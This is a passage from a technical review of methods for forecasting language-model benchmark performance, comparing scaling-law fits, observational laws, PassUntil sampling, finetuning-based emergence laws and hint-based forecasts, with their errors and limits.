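They also compared the power law with two versions of the two-step method. The power law's average error in this comparison was 1.5 points, against 4.4 and 4.7 for the two-step fits, and they attribute the difference to errors accumulating over the two steps. Bhagia and colleagues found the opposite, with an average error of more than 30 points when they predicted accuracy in one step from $N$ and $D$. The studies differ in several ways, including the formula, but the ratio is probably important. With a ratio of 6.7 and dozens of training budgets to fit, an intermediate step mostly adds noise. With a ratio of 80 or 200 and only 16 small models,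 the benefit of using loss as a guide may outweigh the noise. Neither group tested the direct power law at ratios that high.

A single smooth formula cannot describe a score that stays flat, rises, and then rises at a different rate. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, therefore joined several power laws with smooth transitions, which they call breaks. With one break, the formula for an error rate or loss $y$ at scale $x$ is

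$$y = a + b\,x^{-c_0}\left(1 + \left(\frac{x}{d}\right)^{1/w}\right)^{-c_1 w}$$

On logarithmic axes, $c_0$ sets the slope before the break, and $c_1$ sets how much the slope changes at the break. The break is at scale $d$, and $w$ is its width. The constant $a$ is the limit that $y$ approaches, and $b$ shifts the curve up or down. If the curve starts with a flat stretch at chance, $c_0$ is zero. Each further break adds three constants.

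They compared this form with four simpler ones by using each to extrapolate from smaller scales to larger ones. It was the most accurate on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the next best form. However, unless they note otherwise, each plot covers the region around a single break, so the fitted points already contain information about that break.

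If the break lies beyond the data, the method has almost nothing to fit. With $w = 0.5$ and $c_1 = 1$, for example, the term in brackets lowers the reducible part of the error by only 0.5% at a tenth of the break's scale, but by a factor of ten at ten times that scale. For a model with an error rate of 75%, the early change is about 0.4 percentage points, far below the noise of a test with a few hundred questions. A sharper break would change the early error even less. Many values of $d$ therefore fit the early data equally well, including a value so large that the break never matters. Lourie and colleagues describe the same obstacle as a structural break, where the function that describes one part of the curve does not apply to the rest.

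Extra constants can also make forecasts worse when there is no new break. In Krajewski and colleagues' comparison with the two-step fits, the broken law followed the fitted runs more closely than the power law did, but its forecasts were slightly worse (an average error of 2.0 points against 1.5). Each form did better on six of the twelve benchmarks.

### Using public models as the data

Few forecasters can train a series of models of increasing size, and compute is a poor measure for comparing models from different developers. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) replaced compute with a measure of general capability derived from the models' benchmark scores.

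They collected results for 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval. Then they used principal component analysis, which looks for a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and three for about 97%. These three numbers form a capability vector $\mathbf{v}$ for each model. With accuracy $Y$ rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the law has two parts:

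$$\ln\frac{Y}{1 - Y} \approx \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\top}\mathbf{v} + \alpha, \qquad \mathbf{v} \approx \boldsymbol{\theta}_{g}\log C + \boldsymbol{\nu}_{g}$$

The first part applies to all models. In the second part, $\boldsymbol{\theta}_g$ and $\boldsymbol{\nu}_g$ differ for each family $g$, because some developers get more capability than others from the same compute.

For most tests, they fitted the law to 47 models with no more compute than Llama-2-7B (8.4×10²² FLOP) and checked it on the other 30. They included four BIG-Bench tasks on which earlier researchers had reported emergence. They lowered the compute limit for the two arithmetic tasks because too many of the fitted models had nearly perfect scores. The capability measure extrapolated much better than training compute did on the four tasks. They published their fitted laws in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models,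 including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. On the tasks they had used as examples of emergence, the laws still extrapolated accurately.

The tests on AI agents are more limited. The law predicted GPT-4's overall score on two agent benchmarks from weaker models, but the held-out set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other.

The law predicts a model's score on a hard benchmark from that model's scores on the standard ones. This is useful for a model that exists but that nobody has yet tested on the hard benchmark. For a model that does not exist, the forecaster must also predict $\mathbf{v}$, either from compute with the second part of the law or from release dates, and this step adds error. The advance test in 2024 used the new models' actual standard scores, so it did not include that error.

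The method is cheap, however. When predicting the benefit of prompting techniques, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same forecasts as all 47.

### Pass rates on coding and mathematics problems

The best-known forecast of a pass rate (the probability that an attempt at a problem succeeds) is OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 on HumanEval. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to the mean logarithm of the pass rate. OpenAI also found that results on individual problems could get worse with scale while the average improved smoothly.

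The law only works on problems that the small models solve now and then, because it uses the mean logarithm of the pass rate. If a model never solves a problem, its pass rate is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity. OpenAI had set aside the 15 hardest problems.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a similar law on open models. It predicts pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over the benchmark:

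$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E_0(k) + \frac{C_0(k)}{C^{\alpha(k)}}$$

Because the logarithm is taken after averaging, a few unsolved problems don't make the result infinite. All three constants depend on $k$. On GSM8K, the floor $E_0$ fell to almost zero by about 100 attempts per problem. The exponent rose from 0.12 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000, so the pass rate improves faster with compute when a model gets more attempts.

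They used Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with checkpoints covering about five orders of magnitude of compute. Their target was the largest model at the end of its training (about 2×10²² FLOP). They refitted the law many times, changing the limit on the compute of the models included in the fit. With 1 or 100 attempts, forecasts became reliable once the fit included a model within about two orders of magnitude of the target's compute, while 10,000 attempts required a model within about one and a half orders of magnitude.

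At best, the error was about 10% of $-\ln(\text{pass@}k)$. With an error of that size, the forecast would be about 8% or 13% if the true pass rate is 10%, and off by about 1 percentage point if the true rate is 90%.

Based on the Pythia results, one would not have recommended forecasting across three orders of magnitude, as OpenAI attempted. But OpenAI forecast its own model and sorted the problems by difficulty beforehand, whereas the Pythia study used a random sample of 128 problems from each benchmark. It is hard to say how much each difference helped.

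Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the law with parameters and tokens in place of compute. This version fitted the existing models more closely but was not much better at predicting the largest one. A third version used the probability that a model assigns to a written reference solution. Its constants stabilized with models that used up to five orders of magnitude less compute than the target, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. To use this version for a model that has not yet been trained, a forecaster must first predict that probability.

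### Predictors that learn from other training runs

All the methods so far assume a particular formula. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, to forecast the accuracy of language models during training. They trained it on 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, each tested on 66 tasks. For a new run, NeuNeu takes the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the model's loss on individual tokens, then predicts the accuracies for the remaining 80%, so the extrapolation ratio is at most 5.

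NeuNeu's average error was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic curves that convert loss to accuracy. The logistic curves used the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have, while NeuNeu used the run's accuracies so far. These early accuracies appear to matter more, because a version of NeuNeu that had them but no loss data achieved about 90% of the improvement. They are not enough by themselves, though, since LC-PFN, an older network trained on artificial learning curves, also used them and did only about as well as the logistic curves.

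NeuNeu's advantage was greatest on unfamiliar models. On Pythia and on OLMo-Hybrid, which has a different architecture, the logistic curves and a broken scaling law had errors about four times as large as on new runs of familiar models. NeuNeu also predicted accuracy on 13 tasks missing from its training data better than logistic curves fitted to those tasks. All 66 tasks are multiple choice, so these results don't show how well NeuNeu would do on programming or long written answers.

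*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* still uses a formula but changes its input. The researchers run the model on solutions written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record, for example, how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely ones. From 80 such metrics, they choose the one that best predicts the later checkpoints in the early part of the run. A model may be able to predict parts of an expert's solution before it can solve the problem itself, so these metrics can improve before accuracy does.

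In the OLMo-3-7B test described above, which had a ratio of 18, the proxy metric's average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.5 for the sigmoid in log compute and 5.9 for a curve based on loss. The proxy metric gave the best forecast on only five of the ten benchmarks. On OpenBookQA it missed by 6.9 points, while the plain sigmoid was almost exactly right. The test covered only one training run and ten benchmarks, so the ranking of the methods could easily change in another test.

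### When there is no stable trend to fit

*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) surveys what small training runs can predict and cites the finding by Lourie and colleagues that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved predictably.

Forecasts for some of the other 28 tasks might still work. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of loss. They put tasks with sudden rises in a separate group, and those tasks fit a sigmoid better than a line. Once some models are on the rising part of the curve, a sigmoid might predict later scores tolerably well. On the other hand, 39% could be too high, because the classification used all the models at once, and a trend that looks clean in the full data can still be hard to extrapolate from its first half.

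Their comparisons show that the trend of accuracy against loss can change with the loss measure, even when the models and their scores stay the same. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a text, models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve when loss was measured on C4 text. When loss was measured on computer code, the C4 models appeared much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models looked better with one loss measure and the C4 models looked better with the other.

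They also compared two studies that shared ten tasks and found that the trends differed between the studies on three of them. On BoolQ, no trend was visible in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. A trend appeared in the other study, whose models covered a wider range. A forecaster who sees no trend should therefore check whether the models differ enough in loss to reveal one.

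Keeping the training data the same removes part of the problem. *Small-Scale Experiments* reports a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that the relationship between loss and capability holds across changes in scale, architecture and even tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), provided the pretraining data stays fixed. But developers do not keep it fixed for long. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a way to select web documents that resemble benchmark questions. Across more than 500 models trained with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, reaching the same performance took 2.1 times as much compute with a strong existing filter, and 4.7 times as much with no filtering.

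Such a gain moves the whole sigmoid left when compute is on the horizontal axis. On the invented benchmark from the first section, the original recipe scores 60% at 10²⁴ FLOP. Data worth 2.1 times the compute would raise that to 76%, and data worth 4.7 times the compute to 87%. Even a perfect fit to the old recipe's scores could therefore give a forecast 27 points too low.

### Why the reported errors look small

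Researchers have reported forecast errors of 2 or 3 points, but also that most tasks lack a predictable trend. Much of the difference comes from how they choose their tests.

Researchers who fit these curves often choose tasks that are easier to predict. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and Winogrande out of their main set because the results were noisy. They also scored each question by checking which answer text the model gave the highest probability, because small models make measurable progress in that format. The ability to read listed options and reply with a letter does not emerge until a model has several billion parameters. The models they used to fit their curves had at most 1.3 billion, so they would have shown little progress in the letter format.

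Removing runs near chance has a similar effect. Krajewski and colleagues had a sound reason to remove them, since low scores are noisy and disturb the fit. But every fit then starts after accuracy has begun to rise, so the reported errors don't cover the period when a forecast would have been most useful. They acknowledge that extrapolation is reliable only above a compute threshold that differs by task. When they trained models on C4 alone, scores in coding and mathematics stayed at chance, and they fitted curves to the eight benchmarks with scores more than 10 points above chance.

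Scores often change little when a forecast extrapolates by a ratio of only 5 or 6.7. Hu and colleagues compare the logistic curve with a constant forecast, which always gives the average accuracy from the training data for that task. Over the ten benchmarks they list separately, the constant forecast's average error is about 5.5 points, and the curve's is about 3.6. On MMLU the errors are 3.9 and 3.6, so the curve did hardly better than the constant. An error of four points would be good for a score that rose by 50 points, but it could be worse than predicting no change for a score that barely moved.

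The error on a single benchmark can also be much larger than the average. The direct power law's error averaged 2.0 points over twelve benchmarks but was 5.6 points on GSM8K. On LBPP, a programming test, the error was only 1.5 points, but the score was so low that this was 13% of it. Someone forecasting a single benchmark would do better to look at the error on similar tasks, since the average over twelve is a poor guide to any one of them.

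A forecaster can correct for some of this by testing the method at the ratio the real forecast requires, keeping all the tasks, and comparing the result with a forecast of no change. (Such tests have further rules, which apply to every kind of forecast.)

### Choosing a method

The choice of method depends mainly on what data the forecaster has. The errors below are averages under each study's own conditions, so a smaller error does not show that one method is better than another.

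| Method | When to use it | Largest ratio tested | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid in log compute | Known compute, one recipe, and some models past the midpoint | About 18, within one run | 5.5 points |
| Two-step fit | The forecaster can train a ladder and the target is far larger | About 200 (Bhagia and colleagues) | About 4 points |
| Direct power law | Many runs above chance, with a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters | 6.7 (Krajewski and colleagues) | 2.0 points |
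| Broken scaling law | The data already include the change of slope | 6.7 in the same test | 2.5 points |
| Observational law | Compute is unknown, but standard benchmark scores exist | No single ratio; weaker to stronger public models (Ruan and colleagues) | Varies by task; lower than for fits to compute |
| Pass-rate law | Coding or mathematics, with many attempts per problem | Reliable to about 100 (Schaeffer and colleagues) | About 10% of $-\ln(\text{pass@}k)$ |
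| NeuNeu | The target is already in training and has early scores | 5 (Hu and colleagues) | 2.0 points |
| Proxy metric | Early checkpoints and expert solutions are available | About 18, within one run | 2.4 points |

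## Predicting a threshold from models that all score near chance

When every existing model scores near chance, a forecaster can still fit a sigmoid, but curves with very different thresholds will fit the scores equally well. For example, on a benchmark with free-form answers, where the floor is 0% and we assume a ceiling of 100%, a sigmoid with a steepness $k$ of 2 and another with a steepness of 5 can both give a score of 0.5% at 10²² FLOP.

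| Training compute (FLOP) | Score with $k = 2$ | Score with $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.07% | 0.003% |
| 10²² | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10²³ | 3.6% | 43% |
| 10²⁴ | 22% | 99% |

The steep curve reaches 50% at 1.1×10²³ FLOP and the shallow one at 4.4×10²⁴ FLOP, about 39 times as much compute.

At 10²¹ FLOP, the two curves' predicted accuracies differ by a factor of 20, so testing a smaller model trained with that much compute could in principle show which curve is right. But on a 200-question test, that model would have an 87% chance of getting every question wrong under the shallow curve and a 99% chance under the steep one. Even under the shallow curve, the test would need about 4,400 questions for a 95% chance of at least one correct answer.

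Fits to real data fail in the same way. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, which solve fewer than 1% of the problems in AIME, an American mathematics competition. The curve predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%.

A better forecast needs more information from the weak models. Researchers have tried to get it by sampling many more answers, training the models on the task, separating easy questions from hard ones, and giving the models hints.

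### Sampling until the model succeeds

A score of 0 out of 200 is compatible with a true success rate of 0.5% and with one in a million. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, distinguish such cases by letting the model try each question until it succeeds. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers at random and checks each one immediately. It stops after $r$ successes, where $r$ is 1 or 2, and records the number of attempts $K$. The estimated success rate is

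$$\text{PU} = \frac{r}{K}$$

They average this over the questions. To avoid sampling forever, they stop after 10,000 attempts on HumanEval and 100,000 on other tasks.

PU is a maximum likelihood estimate, but it is biased upward when $r$ is small. With $r = 1$ and a true success rate of 1%, the estimates average 4.7%, because a success on the first attempt gives 100%. If sampling continues until at least two successes, $(r-1)/(K-1)$ is an unbiased alternative.

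To extrapolate, they use a formula of the same form as the direct power law for accuracy, with the number of parameters $N$ in place of compute:

$$-\ln \text{PU} = c\,N^{-\alpha}$$

It follows from the scaling law for loss if the loss on every token of the correct answer falls towards zero with the same exponent. A plot of $\ln(-\ln \text{PU})$ against $\ln N$ is a straight line.

Hu and colleagues trained two series of models from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code alone and one on code and ordinary text. They fitted the formula to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and used it to predict the performance of the 2.4-billion-parameter model, which took about 2.5 times as much compute to train as the 1.5-billion-parameter one. Besides HumanEval, they used two BIG-Bench tasks. In Date Understanding, the model answers questions about dates, and in Emoji Movie, it names the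 film that a row of emojis describes.

They also fitted each question separately, because models improve on some questions much sooner than on others. As the models grew from 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the success rate on one HumanEval problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On another, it was zero for the three smallest models and reached only 0.8%. For questions that small models almost never solve, the researchers estimated the success rate from the loss on the correct answer.

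| Task (training data) | True success rate | Forecast from the average | Forecast from separate questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (code and text) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (code and text) | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie (code and text) | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The paper's abstract gives the best of these results, an error of 0.05% of the true value. The other three question-by-question forecasts were off by 2.9%, 1.7% and 19%. On Emoji Movie, the simpler fit to the average was more accurate than the question-by-question forecast.

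These results are good evidence that a model can improve steadily while an ordinary test shows no improvement. They are weaker evidence that the method can predict a steep rise, because the target model was only slightly larger than the models used in the fit and still succeeded less than 0.4% of the time on two of the tasks.

At such low rates, lucky guesses can hide real progress. The researchers removed nine of the 50 sampled films because their titles are common words, such as "it", which large and small models produced about equally often. Lucky guesses also make PassUntil unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, where a model that knows nothing is right about a quarter of the time.

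The number of attempts needed rises quickly as models get weaker, because a model with a success rate of $p$ needs $1/p$ attempts per success on average. Suppose the exponent $\alpha$ is 0.3. A model with a tenth of the parameters then has about twice the value of $-\ln \text{PU}$, so its success rate is about the square of the larger model's. If the larger model needs 100 attempts per success, the smaller one needs about 10,000, and a model with a hundredth of the parameters needs about 100 million.

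The formula also failed on some tasks. On five of eight BIG-Bench tasks that require a model to follow an unusual pattern from examples, the success rate grew faster than the formula allows. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms that can solve the same question, and that its success rate follows whichever works best. A hypothetical case shows what this would do to a forecast:

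| Parameters | Mechanism A succeeds | Mechanism B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.25% | 0.0000002% |
| 1 billion | 0.82% | 0.25% |
| 10 billion | 2.1% | 17% |

Both mechanisms follow the formula exactly. A forecaster who fits the two smaller models sees only mechanism A and predicts that the largest will score 2.1%, when it would score 17%. A curve with two mechanisms fit the data on these tasks better than the plain formula, but the researchers fitted it after seeing the results and did not use it to predict anything. They acknowledge they do not know whether such mechanisms exist.

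### Finetuning to move the threshold

Finetuning means training a model further on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that after finetuning, scores begin to rise above chance in weaker models, and that finetuning on more examples shifts this threshold to still weaker models. They used this pattern to predict the threshold for models that are not finetuned and are given only a few solved examples in the prompt.

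They measure scale by pretraining loss, because models of different sizes with the same loss score about the same. Their curve is flat at first and then rises in a straight line:

$$\text{Score} = A\,\max(E - L,\ 0) + B$$

Here $L$ is the model's pretraining loss, $B$ is the floor and $A$ is the slope of the rise. The bend at $E$ is the emergence threshold. A higher $E$ means that weaker models can already do the task. The threshold depends on the number of finetuning examples $D$ through what they call an emergence law:

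$$E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

A forecaster finetunes weak models on subsets of different sizes, fits all the constants together, and then sets $D$ to the number of examples in the prompt to get the threshold without finetuning. With invented values of $k = 0.05$, $\alpha = 1$ and $C = 1.6$, the threshold is a loss of 2.03 after finetuning on 5,000 examples, 1.91 after finetuning on 500, and 1.68 with five examples in the prompt. Someone whose best model has a loss of 1.8 would see scores rise in both finetuned series but not with prompting alone, and could calculate that the loss has to fall by another 0.12 to reach the prompting threshold.

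The tests used OpenLLaMA, an open series with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, including checkpoints. They fitted the law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which scored near chance, and checked it on the larger models. The four benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, the predicted threshold fell within 0.1 nats of the true one, the limit they had set for success. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural.)

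To test how far ahead the method can forecast, they removed the most capable of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and repeated the fit. They then compared the compute of the weakest set of models that still gave a successful forecast with that of the first model past the threshold.

| Benchmark | How far ahead, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 2.3 times |
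| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure counts the earliest success, although one forecast made with more data narrowly failed.

A tolerance of 0.1 nats is fairly generous at this scale. In the Chinchilla formula from the first section, a model with 3 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter needs about 3.7 times the compute to lower its loss by 0.1. This conversion is rough because OpenLLaMA used different training text, but it means a forecast could count as a success and still be off in compute by about as large a factor as the method can predict ahead. Many of the actual errors were much smaller than 0.1.

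Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The largest LLaMA 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, solved 0.16% of them. After finetuning the three open LLaMA 2 models, they predicted that the rise would most likely begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model to test this prediction.

The method requires access to the model's weights, a supply of training examples, and many finetuning runs. The most informative runs use only a few hundred examples, since these are closest to the case of interest. The researchers don't know why finetuning moves the threshold. It may bring out an ability the model already has, or speed up a change that further pretraining would have caused anyway. If finetuning teaches something that pretraining on more text would not, the extrapolation could predict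 a rise that never comes.

### Separating easy questions from hard ones

An average can stay flat because its parts move in opposite directions. *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) looked for this in 56 public models by sorting multiple-choice questions by difficulty.

They scored each question with a variant of the Brier score, $-(1 - q_{\text{correct}})^2$, where $q_{\text{correct}}$ is the correct option's share of the probability. The score runs from −1 to 0, and higher is better. A question's difficulty is its average score over all the models below the emergence threshold.

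On easy questions, scores first improved with compute, then got worse, and then improved again. On hard questions, they first got worse and then improved. Below the threshold the two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. The average began to rise steeply at about the point where scores on easy questions started improving again. Six tasks showed this pattern to varying degrees, including MMLU and two BIG-Bench tasks on arithmetic and Persian.

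Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions contain a trap that slightly better models fall into. For example, one MMLU question asks from where to where heat *doesn't* flow. Small models assigned an average probability of 18% to the correct option and 29% to the option that would have been correct without the "doesn't". For easy questions, Wu and Lo point to deep double descent, in which test error falls, rises and falls again as neural networks grow.

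Luck could explain part of the pattern. If small models choose options arbitrarily but become more confident in those choices as they grow, their scores would improve on questions where the arbitrary choice happens to be right and get worse on the others. Sorting the questions by those same scores would then label the lucky ones "easy". One MMLU question ranked among the easiest asks what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935. The answer is 90%, the highest of the four options, and few people would call the question easy. Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would help separate luck from difficulty.

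Their forecasting method, Slice-and-Sandwich, uses only models below the threshold. It has four steps:

1. Sort the questions into easy, medium and hard groups.
2. Fit a polynomial in log compute to the scores of the easy group (degree 5) and another to those of the hard group (degree 2).
3. Extend both curves and take their average as the forecast for the whole benchmark.
4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same small models.

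On MMLU, the Slice-and-Sandwich forecast rose steeply where the true scores did, while a sigmoid fitted to the same models missed the rise. On arithmetic, the sigmoid came reasonably close but did not capture how the rise sped up. On a BIG-Bench test of analogies, Slice-and-Sandwich predicted the rise but overestimated it, while the sigmoid was flat.

This comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Wu and Lo marked the threshold by hand on a plot that included the larger models. On MMLU they put it at about 3×10²² FLOP and used every model below that point. A forecaster working before the rise would not know where to set the cutoff, or whether the latest models were near a threshold. When Wu and Lo lowered the cutoff to 2×10²² FLOP, the degree-5 forecast for MMLU failed.

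Polynomials are also a poor choice for extrapolation, since they have no ceiling and the highest power soon dominates. Wu and Lo measure compute as $M = \log_{10}(C/10^{21})$. A term of $0.01M^5$ adds only 0.08 to the score at their MMLU threshold, where $M$ is 1.5. At 10²⁴ FLOP, where $M$ is 3, it adds 2.4, on a scale one unit wide. A small error in that term's coefficient can therefore make the forecast badly wrong.

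The researchers considered only odd polynomial degrees for the easy group and even degrees for the hard one, partly because they had already seen both groups improve beyond the threshold. Forecasts were poor with degree 7 for the easy group and with degrees 4 and 6 for the hard group. The method takes little compute and is worth trying as a diagnostic, but these tests don't show that it could have predicted any of the thresholds in advance.

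### Giving the models hints

A model that cannot solve a problem may be able to finish a solution that someone else started. Van Adrichem and colleagues use this to turn one benchmark into a series of easier ones. They index the series by a hint level $H$, where $H = 0$ is the original test.

They tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a correct solution in the prompt. At $H = 0.4$ the model sees the first 40%.
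- Masking shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. At $H = 0.4$ it hides a random 60% of them.
- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. Before choosing a token, a language model gives every candidate a number called a logit. The method adds $H$ times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test.

For truncation and masking, they removed the final answer from the solutions so that the model could not simply copy it.

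With hints, even very weak models score clearly above chance. Delphi is an open scaling ladder with training budgets from 3×10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP. Without hints, all its models below 10²² FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2% on GSM8K. With hints from masking at $H = 0.5$, every model from 9×10¹⁸ FLOP upwards scored above 7%.

The forecast comes from a joint law that covers scale and hints together:

$$S(x, H) = \max\!\left(F,\ \ell + \frac{A - \ell}{1 + e^{-(\beta_1 x + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

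Here $x$ is log compute, or log parameter count where compute is unknown. $F$ is the flat floor before the rise, and $\ell$ and $A$ are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid. Fitting the law to every hint level and setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for the original benchmark.

Invented numbers show how this works. To keep the arithmetic simple, the floor is 0% and the ceiling 100%.

| Hint level | Model with 10²⁰ FLOP | Model with 10²¹ FLOP |
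|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.7% | 27% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 88% |

On a 200-question test, both models would most likely score zero without hints, and the forecaster would learn nothing about the slope. At $H = 0.5$, their log-odds, $\ln(S/(1-S))$, are −3 and −1, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 2. Raising $H$ from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 3 to both, so a full unit of hint adds 10. Removing the hint of 0.5 lowers the larger model's log-odds from −1 to −6. Three further tenfold increases in compute would raise them to zero, so a model would reach 50% without hints at 10²⁴ FLOP.

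This calculation assumes that a hint is worth the same at every level. If a full unit were worth only 8 below $H = 0.5$, the 50% point would be at about 3×10²³ FLOP. The method replaces a long extrapolation in compute with a shorter one in hints, which can also be wrong. For example, truncation hardly helps until the model sees most of the solution.

#### Results on Delphi

Van Adrichem and colleagues used logit mixing to fit the law to Delphi models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, then forecast the GSM8K score of the model trained with 10²³ FLOP, 1,000 times as much compute. The forecast was within 3 points of the true score, 25.9%. The baseline forecast, from a sigmoid fitted to the same models' scores without hints, was 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10²² FLOP improved the baseline forecast by only one point.

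With only the three smallest models, the baseline overshot instead. Because its error can go in either direction, a forecaster cannot correct for it by always moving the predicted rise earlier or later.

Repeating the forecast with nine sets of smaller models gave an average error of 3.3 points and a maximum error of 6.6. These results depended on training several models with different random seeds at almost every budget. With one seed per budget, the usual practice, the average error was 10.2 points.

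A two-step fit through loss did badly on the same ladder. When both steps used only the small models, it predicted a score of almost zero for the largest model. The original problem remains because the step from loss to accuracy still has to be fitted to scores near zero.

#### Results on other models

Logit mixing needs a teacher that is stronger on the benchmark and normally splits text into the same tokens as the weaker model. For the Delphi family, the teacher was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the correct solution in its prompt as a hint. Other model families had no suitable outside teacher. Using a family's own larger models as teachers mostly gave poor forecasts, and their solutions sometimes openly mentioned the hint.

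Truncation and masking need only worked solutions, so the researchers could test them more widely. They averaged the two methods' forecasts and compared this combined forecast with the baseline on Delphi, three versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's Gemma-3. The benchmarks were GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The combined forecast beat the baseline in 17 of 19 comparisons. Across the families and benchmarks, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

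The baseline in these tests is weak because it has only two constants and the researchers chose cases where it has almost nothing to fit. On Delphi, masking alone gave forecasts that were too low and truncation alone gave forecasts that were too high, so part of the average's accuracy came from errors cancelling out. They may not cancel on another benchmark.

The main comparison also leaves out any family whose models all scored zero on a benchmark, because predicting zero would be trivial. But a forecaster does not know beforehand that the largest model will also score zero, and including those cases would show whether the method predicts increases that do not happen.

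#### Which hints carry information

Not every way of making a benchmark easier helps. Suppose the tester gives a model the correct answer with probability $H$ and otherwise lets it try. Its score is then

$$S(H) = H + (1 - H)\,S(0)$$

If two models both score zero without help and also score the same at every hint level, even though one is much closer to solving the problems, the hints add no information beyond the original scores. A useful hint has to help the better model more.

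van Adrichem and colleagues tested this on seven models that solve between 0.06% and 0.81% of AIME problems. They established the true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. A single attempt per problem with truncation hints recovered that order about as well as five attempts without hints. On Humanity's Last Exam, one hinted attempt was worth about six. Ranking the models by their loss on the correct solutions was no better than chance on that benchmark, although loss is the usual way to compare models that all score zero.

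### Cost, access and reach

Hints have by far the longest tested reach, but the four methods predict different things. PassUntil and hints predict a score, finetuning predicts the loss at which a rise begins, and Slice-and-Sandwich predicts the shape of a rise whose starting point the researchers had already marked.

| Method | What the forecaster needs | Main cost | Tested reach in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
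| PassUntil | Free-form answers and an automatic checker | Up to 100,000 attempts per question | About 2.5 times |
| Finetuning | Model weights and training examples | Many finetuning runs | 1.9 to 4.3 times |
| Slice-and-Sandwich | Option probabilities from many models | One ordinary test per model | No clear figure, because the fit runs right up to the threshold |
| Truncation and masking | A worked solution to every question | Tests at about ten hint levels | Beat the baseline in 17 of 19 cases, at various ratios |
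| Logit mixing | Worked solutions, logits, a suitable teacher and several seeds | Tests at 29 hint levels, plus extra training runs | 1,000 times, within 3 points |

PassUntil is the simplest choice when the weak models succeed at least once in a few thousand attempts. Below that rate, hints require far fewer answers. The masking tests on GSM8K took about 98,000 answers per Delphi model, covering 256 questions at all hint levels. If a model succeeded once in 100,000 attempts, PassUntil would need about 26 million answers to get one success on each question.

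The evidence that logit mixing can predict far ahead comes from one model ladder and one benchmark, and other groups have had little time to repeat the test.

All four groups tested their methods mainly on benchmarks where scores eventually rose. Their results therefore show how well the methods predict when scores will rise, but they show little about how often the methods would predict a rise that never happens.

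### Agent tasks and dangerous capabilities

None of the four groups forecast an AI agent's score on a multi-step task, and none tested a dangerous capability. The nearest case is the APPS forecast, which concerns difficult programming problems but not agents. Nobody could check that forecast.

Repeated sampling would be very expensive for tests of agents. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a model attacks a simulated computer network. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that each run costs about $3,000 to $5,000. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, PassUntil would need about 100 runs to get one success, which would cost $300,000 to $500,000.

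Finetuning may not move the threshold as reliably for agents. Snell and colleagues expect it to be less effective where a model has to combine many different skills. Another drawback is that, for dangerous tasks, the forecaster has to train models to do what the forecast is meant to warn about.

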